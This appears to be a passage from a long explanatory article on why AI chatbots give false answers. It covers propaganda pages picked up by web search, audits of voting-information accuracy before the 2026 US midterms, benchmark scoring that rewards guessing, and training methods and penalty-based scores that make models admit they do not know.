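Sometimes the search works and the model reports the page accurately, but the page is false. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, one Gemini model correctly found no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, with links to fake news articles as evidence.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited ten chatbots with questions about known falsehoods. According to The Decoder, the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had gained live web search. Over the same year, false answers rose from 18% to 35% of all questions, and correct answers rose from about 51% to 65%. False answers also rose as a share of the questions the chatbots attempted, from 26% to 35%, so attempting more questions doesn't fully explain the increase.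 NewsGuard blames false pages that propagandists publish for the chatbots to find, though the models also changed during that year.

A newer test was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR asked chatbots about false narratives, and they correctly debunked them about three quarters of the time. Caulfield, whom NPR interviewed, thought a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three quarters of a class did as well with a traditional search engine, though this was an informed opinion and not based on measured student performance.

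### Voting deadlines

Questions about voting rules are hard to answer through web search even when nobody is posting false information. States United's *AI and Elections* points out that deadlines and procedures differ between states and change with each election, so a search can return an accurate official page for the wrong state or year.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could lead a voter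 to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

About one in three of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming every product gave the same number of answers. Voting questions asked in Spanish led to a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

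*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, found problems in 29% of answers to general questions in English. More than half of the problem answers were incomplete or unclear. Only 12% of all answers were inaccurate or outdated, which is close to Gardner's figure.

McQue (2026) brought the test to a wider audience in an NPR article, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the companies' replies. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because part of the test used an API. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API with the web version and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. OpenAI objected to an experiment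 designed to "elicit a particular response", apparently referring to NPR's separate attempt to get chatbots to recommend candidates.

In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. The dates could have come from memory, from a page about another election or from a misreading of the right page. The researchers collected more than 1.5 million citations, so when an answer had links, they could compare each wrong date with the cited page to tell these causes apart.

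A developer can avoid much of the problem by not relying on the open web for such questions. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show voting information from Democracy Works, a partner organisation, when American users asked about it. This works only if the partner keeps its data current and ChatGPT recognises the question.

These tests would be hard to repeat exactly. Google does not publish a version number for the model behind AI Overviews, and the voting and EBU summaries give product names but not model versions. Full Fact specified its three Gemini models but used whichever versions of ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 the API supplied.

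The tests also don't compare chatbots with people using an ordinary search engine. Xu and colleagues come nearest by comparing sources. On a 0-to-1 credibility scale, the pages cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, and all the links on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But the top link alone averaged 0.78, slightly above the overviews' sources for the same searches. Someone who opened the first result might therefore do as well as someone who read the overview, or might misread the page. To find out, researchers could give voters the same questions about deadlines, have half use a chatbot and half an ordinary search engine, and count the wrong dates.

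## Training models to admit that they do not know

A chatbot that can't find a reliable registration deadline could admit that it doesn't know the date. Kalai and colleagues argue that models seldom do so because the tests developers use to compare them give no credit for it.

### Why guessing pays

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect p points if it answers and none if it declines. Even a birthday picked at random, with a p of 1/365, scores higher on average than "I don't know". This also applies to models with search, because the test still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

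The importance of this argument depends on how many tests give no credit for declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave none. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide suggests that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's older model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. Kalai and colleagues point out that o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

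Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers, as the SAT once did, and to tell the model the penalty in advance. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds.) A model that is 90% sure can expect 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points and should answer. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points and should decline.

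With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −56 per 100 SimpleQA questions and o4-mini −201. Both would do worse than a program that declines every question, which would score 0. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the more cautious model, was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, well short of the 75% needed to break even. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had told either model about such a penalty.

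Earlier hallucination tests already deducted points for errors, but most didn't tell the model how large the penalty was. Without that information, answering often and abstaining often can both be sensible, and which scores higher depends on the penalty. If the instructions state a confidence threshold, one model can be best at every threshold by answering only when its confidence is high enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. They also want the main benchmarks, including coding tests, to state such thresholds, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when dozens of others reward guessing.

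They do not test whether different grading would change how models behave. Their case rests on the incentive and on the survey of benchmarks.

### Familiar names

A model can decline the right questions only if something inside it distinguishes what it knows from what it doesn't. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) and traced how they affect one another and the answer.

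This model declines to answer by default. One circuit is active for any question and pushes the model to reply that it has too little information. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, a feature for known entities becomes active and suppresses that circuit, so the model answers. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin does not activate the feature, so the model declines.

To check that the features caused this behaviour, the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin. The model then said, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

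The same thing can happen without any interference. If the model recognises a name but has stored nothing else about the person, the known-entity feature may still suppress the default. The model then produces a plausible answer.

The signal can fail because it depends on how familiar the name is, even when the question is about a particular fact. This would explain why the models in Fan and colleagues' experiment declined more often for imaginary paintings than for real but obscure ones. It may also fit Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case, if ChatGPT works in a similar way and had picked up a few true details about him. The signal also wouldn't stop a model from confusing two famous scientists, because both names are familiar.

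Anthropic's evidence comes from one model that is now old. The company also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

### Rewarding answers that contain no errors

To make a model decline to answer more reliably, a developer can reward it for declining. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with two Qwen3 reasoning models of 4 and 8 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

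GPT-4.1 first selected requests from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, choosing those whose responses contained facts that software could check. The team then searched Google for each request and saved up to ten relevant web pages. They dropped requests with fewer than three pages because that was too little evidence to check a response against.

During training, the model wrote several responses to each request. For each response, software picked the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then compared the whole response with those passages. The reward r was 1 if it found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. Training then adjusted the weights according to how each response compared with the others in its group:

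A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

A positive A makes a response more probable, and a negative A makes it less probable.

Suppose the model answers a question about a composer's birthday four times, with three wrong dates and one "I don't know". The rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. "I don't know" gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong date gets about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to decline. If it instead gives three right dates and one "I don't know", all four rewards are 1 and every A is zero. (The formula would divide zero by zero here, so there is simply nothing to learn from the group.)

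This reward never favours a right answer over declining. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 from answering and 1 from declining, so the reward alone would teach it to decline unless it was certain. In the terms of Kalai and colleagues, the threshold t is 1. A second term prevents this by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ original model)

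where KL measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, as it does in self-distillation. The cheapest way to earn the reward is then to keep giving the right answers the model already gave and to replace the wrong ones. When Chen and colleagues set β too low, the model learned to write very short, uninformative responses that left little to contradict.

### Binary and graded rewards

The main alternative is a graded reward, VeriScore, which splits a response into claims and rewards the share that the evidence supports. The table compares the two rewards and several other kinds of training on the 8-billion-weight model. AlpacaEval uses another model to judge the general quality of chat responses.

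| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on its most accurate responses | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse responses | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

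The reward for general quality made long answers less accurate, which gives Kalai and colleagues' argument some of the experimental support it lacks. When Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in one sample response, the quality judge raised the response's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The graded reward made answers more accurate but worse to read. A response with nine true claims and one false one earns 0.9. If the model adds ten obvious truths, the reward rises to 0.95 even though the error remains. The binary reward gives both versions zero. Models trained with the graded reward drifted towards vague statements and true but irrelevant facts.

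The binary scale is only part of the difference. Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a cut-off at 0.5 still hurt response quality. Comparing the whole response with the evidence seems to matter too, and is two to four times as fast as checking claims separately.

Binary training shortened the model's biographies from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims hardly changed, falling from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false or unsupported.

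The training's effect is clearest on short questions. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. That is a drop of 44.4 percentage points, or a relative drop of 62%, though the paper's summary describes it as 44.4% fewer wrong answers.

| Per 100 PopQA questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4 | 18.0 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 |
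| Declined | 8.4 | 55.2 |

The model gave two or three fewer right answers and 44 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. By most standards that is a good trade-off, but more than half of the answers it still gave were wrong, so it was still unreliable.

The comparison calls for some caution. Chen and colleagues stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, so they chose the finished model partly by those tests. The graded-reward model in the table fell by well over 10% on AlpacaEval, and the team may not have stopped the two runs at comparable points. The reward also checks only for contradictions, so a false claim passes if the saved pages don't mention the subject.

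### Two ways to score 42

AA-Omniscience applies a version of the penalty that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer has a more than 50% chance of being right.

The prompt does invite models to decline. The version that Jackson and colleagues published instructs the model to say clearly if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". It does not state the penalty for a wrong answer, so a model that is 60% sure has no basis for choosing between answering and declining. People rarely include such an invitation when they ask a chatbot a question, so guessing could well be more common in ordinary use.

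In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported results for two new models on the original version of the test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 15%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 63% and 51%. Since the hallucination rate is a share of the questions a model did not get right, the number of wrong answers per 100 questions is

- Argon: 15% of 50, or 7.5
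- Astra: 51% of 37, or 18.9

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 63 |
| Wrong | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Declined or partly right | 42.5 | 18.1 |
| Right minus wrong | 42.5 | 44.1 |

The published net scores are 42 and 43, and rounding explains the small differences. Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon and about 11 more wrong ones, so the two almost cancel. Its net score improved about as much as if 53% of these roughly 24 extra answers had been right and the rest wrong.

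The tie depends entirely on the penalty. The next table applies other penalties to the same counts.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Threshold | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 46 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 43 | 44 |
| 3 | 75% | 28 | 6 |
| 9 | 90% | −18 | −107 |

Astra is the better model for a pub quiz, but Argon is better for drug doses, where an error is much worse than a blank. At the strictest threshold, however, even Argon does worse than a program that always declines to answer. Either model might have answered differently if the instructions had stated the penalties for errors and blanks.

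### The newer version of the test

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and leaves out those that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Claude Fable 5.2 led v1.1 in December, but two Google models had the lowest hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon's rate at the high setting as 11%.

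| Per 100 questions on v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | Gemini 4 Argon, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 58 | 48 |
| Wrong | 12 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Declined or partly right | 9 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Net score | 67 | 54 | 46 |

Fable's lead comes from its greater knowledge. With a penalty of 3 points instead of 1, Fable would score 43 and Argon 42. Argon's caution also makes it less useful to someone who wants an answer, because about half the time it gives neither a fully right answer nor a wrong one.

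Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy on the test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' request for a main scoreboard that counts errors.

However, the hallucination rate is an awkward measure for this purpose. If Fable answered one more question in every 100 correctly instead of declining it, its rate would rise from 57% to 60% (12 out of 20), even though it made no more errors. Its contribution to the overall ranking would fall slightly, from 10.04 points to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem.

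### What new generations changed

A new generation of models is the closest thing to full retraining that users normally see. Developers usually train these models from scratch, but on more and newer text rather than a corrected copy of the old text.

Accuracy has risen quickly. When Jackson and colleagues released the original version of the test in November 2025, no model exceeded 39%, and they reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 63% on the original version.

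Per 100 questions, GPT-5 gave 39 right answers and about 49 wrong ones. Astra gave 24 more right answers and about 30 fewer wrong ones, while declined and partly right answers combined rose by only six or seven. Most of the drop in wrong answers therefore came from getting more questions right. In the PopQA experiment, by contrast, right answers fell slightly, and the model declined to answer where it had previously made errors.

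Retraining may not account for all of the improvement. Astra ran at its maximum reasoning setting and GPT-5 at its high one, and reasoning helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The two models also differ in many other ways.

The tendency to guess has changed less. When Astra did not get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer about half the time. On v1.1, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a hallucination rate of 50%, and Fable's is higher. More training text supplies more facts, but it also contains more facts that appear only once, and the singleton bound applies to those too.

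Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not consistently less prone to hallucinate. In 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered 16% of the questions correctly, yet its net score was higher than GPT-5's because its hallucination rate was only 26%. Kalai and colleagues argue that declining can be easier for a small model because one that has learned no Māori can decline every question in the language, while one that has learned a little must estimate whether it can answer correctly.

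### Withholding an error without correcting it

A more cautious model can give fewer correct answers. On the original test, Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, an earlier Google model. Argon may be able to answer fewer of the questions, or it may decline some that it could have answered correctly. Giving both models the same questions and requiring an answer to each would distinguish between the two explanations.

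Chen and colleagues did this with their own model. When it had to give its best guess on PopQA, it was right 20.2% of the time before training and 20.6% afterwards. Training had not reduced the number of questions it could answer correctly, so it lost right answers in the ordinary test because it declined too often.

The same result supports the main objection to this remedy, that it withholds errors without correcting them. The training added no knowledge to the model, and a user who told it to guess would still get a wrong answer about four times in five. Declining to answer also hides facts that the model has stored but can't recall immediately.

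Training a model to admit that it does not know would be a partial remedy for the two people behind the privacy complaints. If the model had declined to give Max Schrems's date of birth, that would have met much of his complaint, but not noyb's argument about false data inside the system. Such training also doesn't guarantee that a model will decline to answer questions about any particular person, because it changes how often the model declines in general.

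A confidence threshold, like asking the same question twice, lets through falsehoods that a model has learned well. Chen and colleagues' method instead compares responses with outside evidence, so it can penalise a confident falsehood during training, provided that a training request elicits it and the saved pages contradict it.

Declining to answer is more useful when another source can supply the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with modest knowledge may suit systems with search, because a model that recognizes it doesn't know a fact can look it up, while one that guesses may never search. When the model does search, the user waits a few seconds longer instead of going without an answer, although the search can introduce errors of its own.
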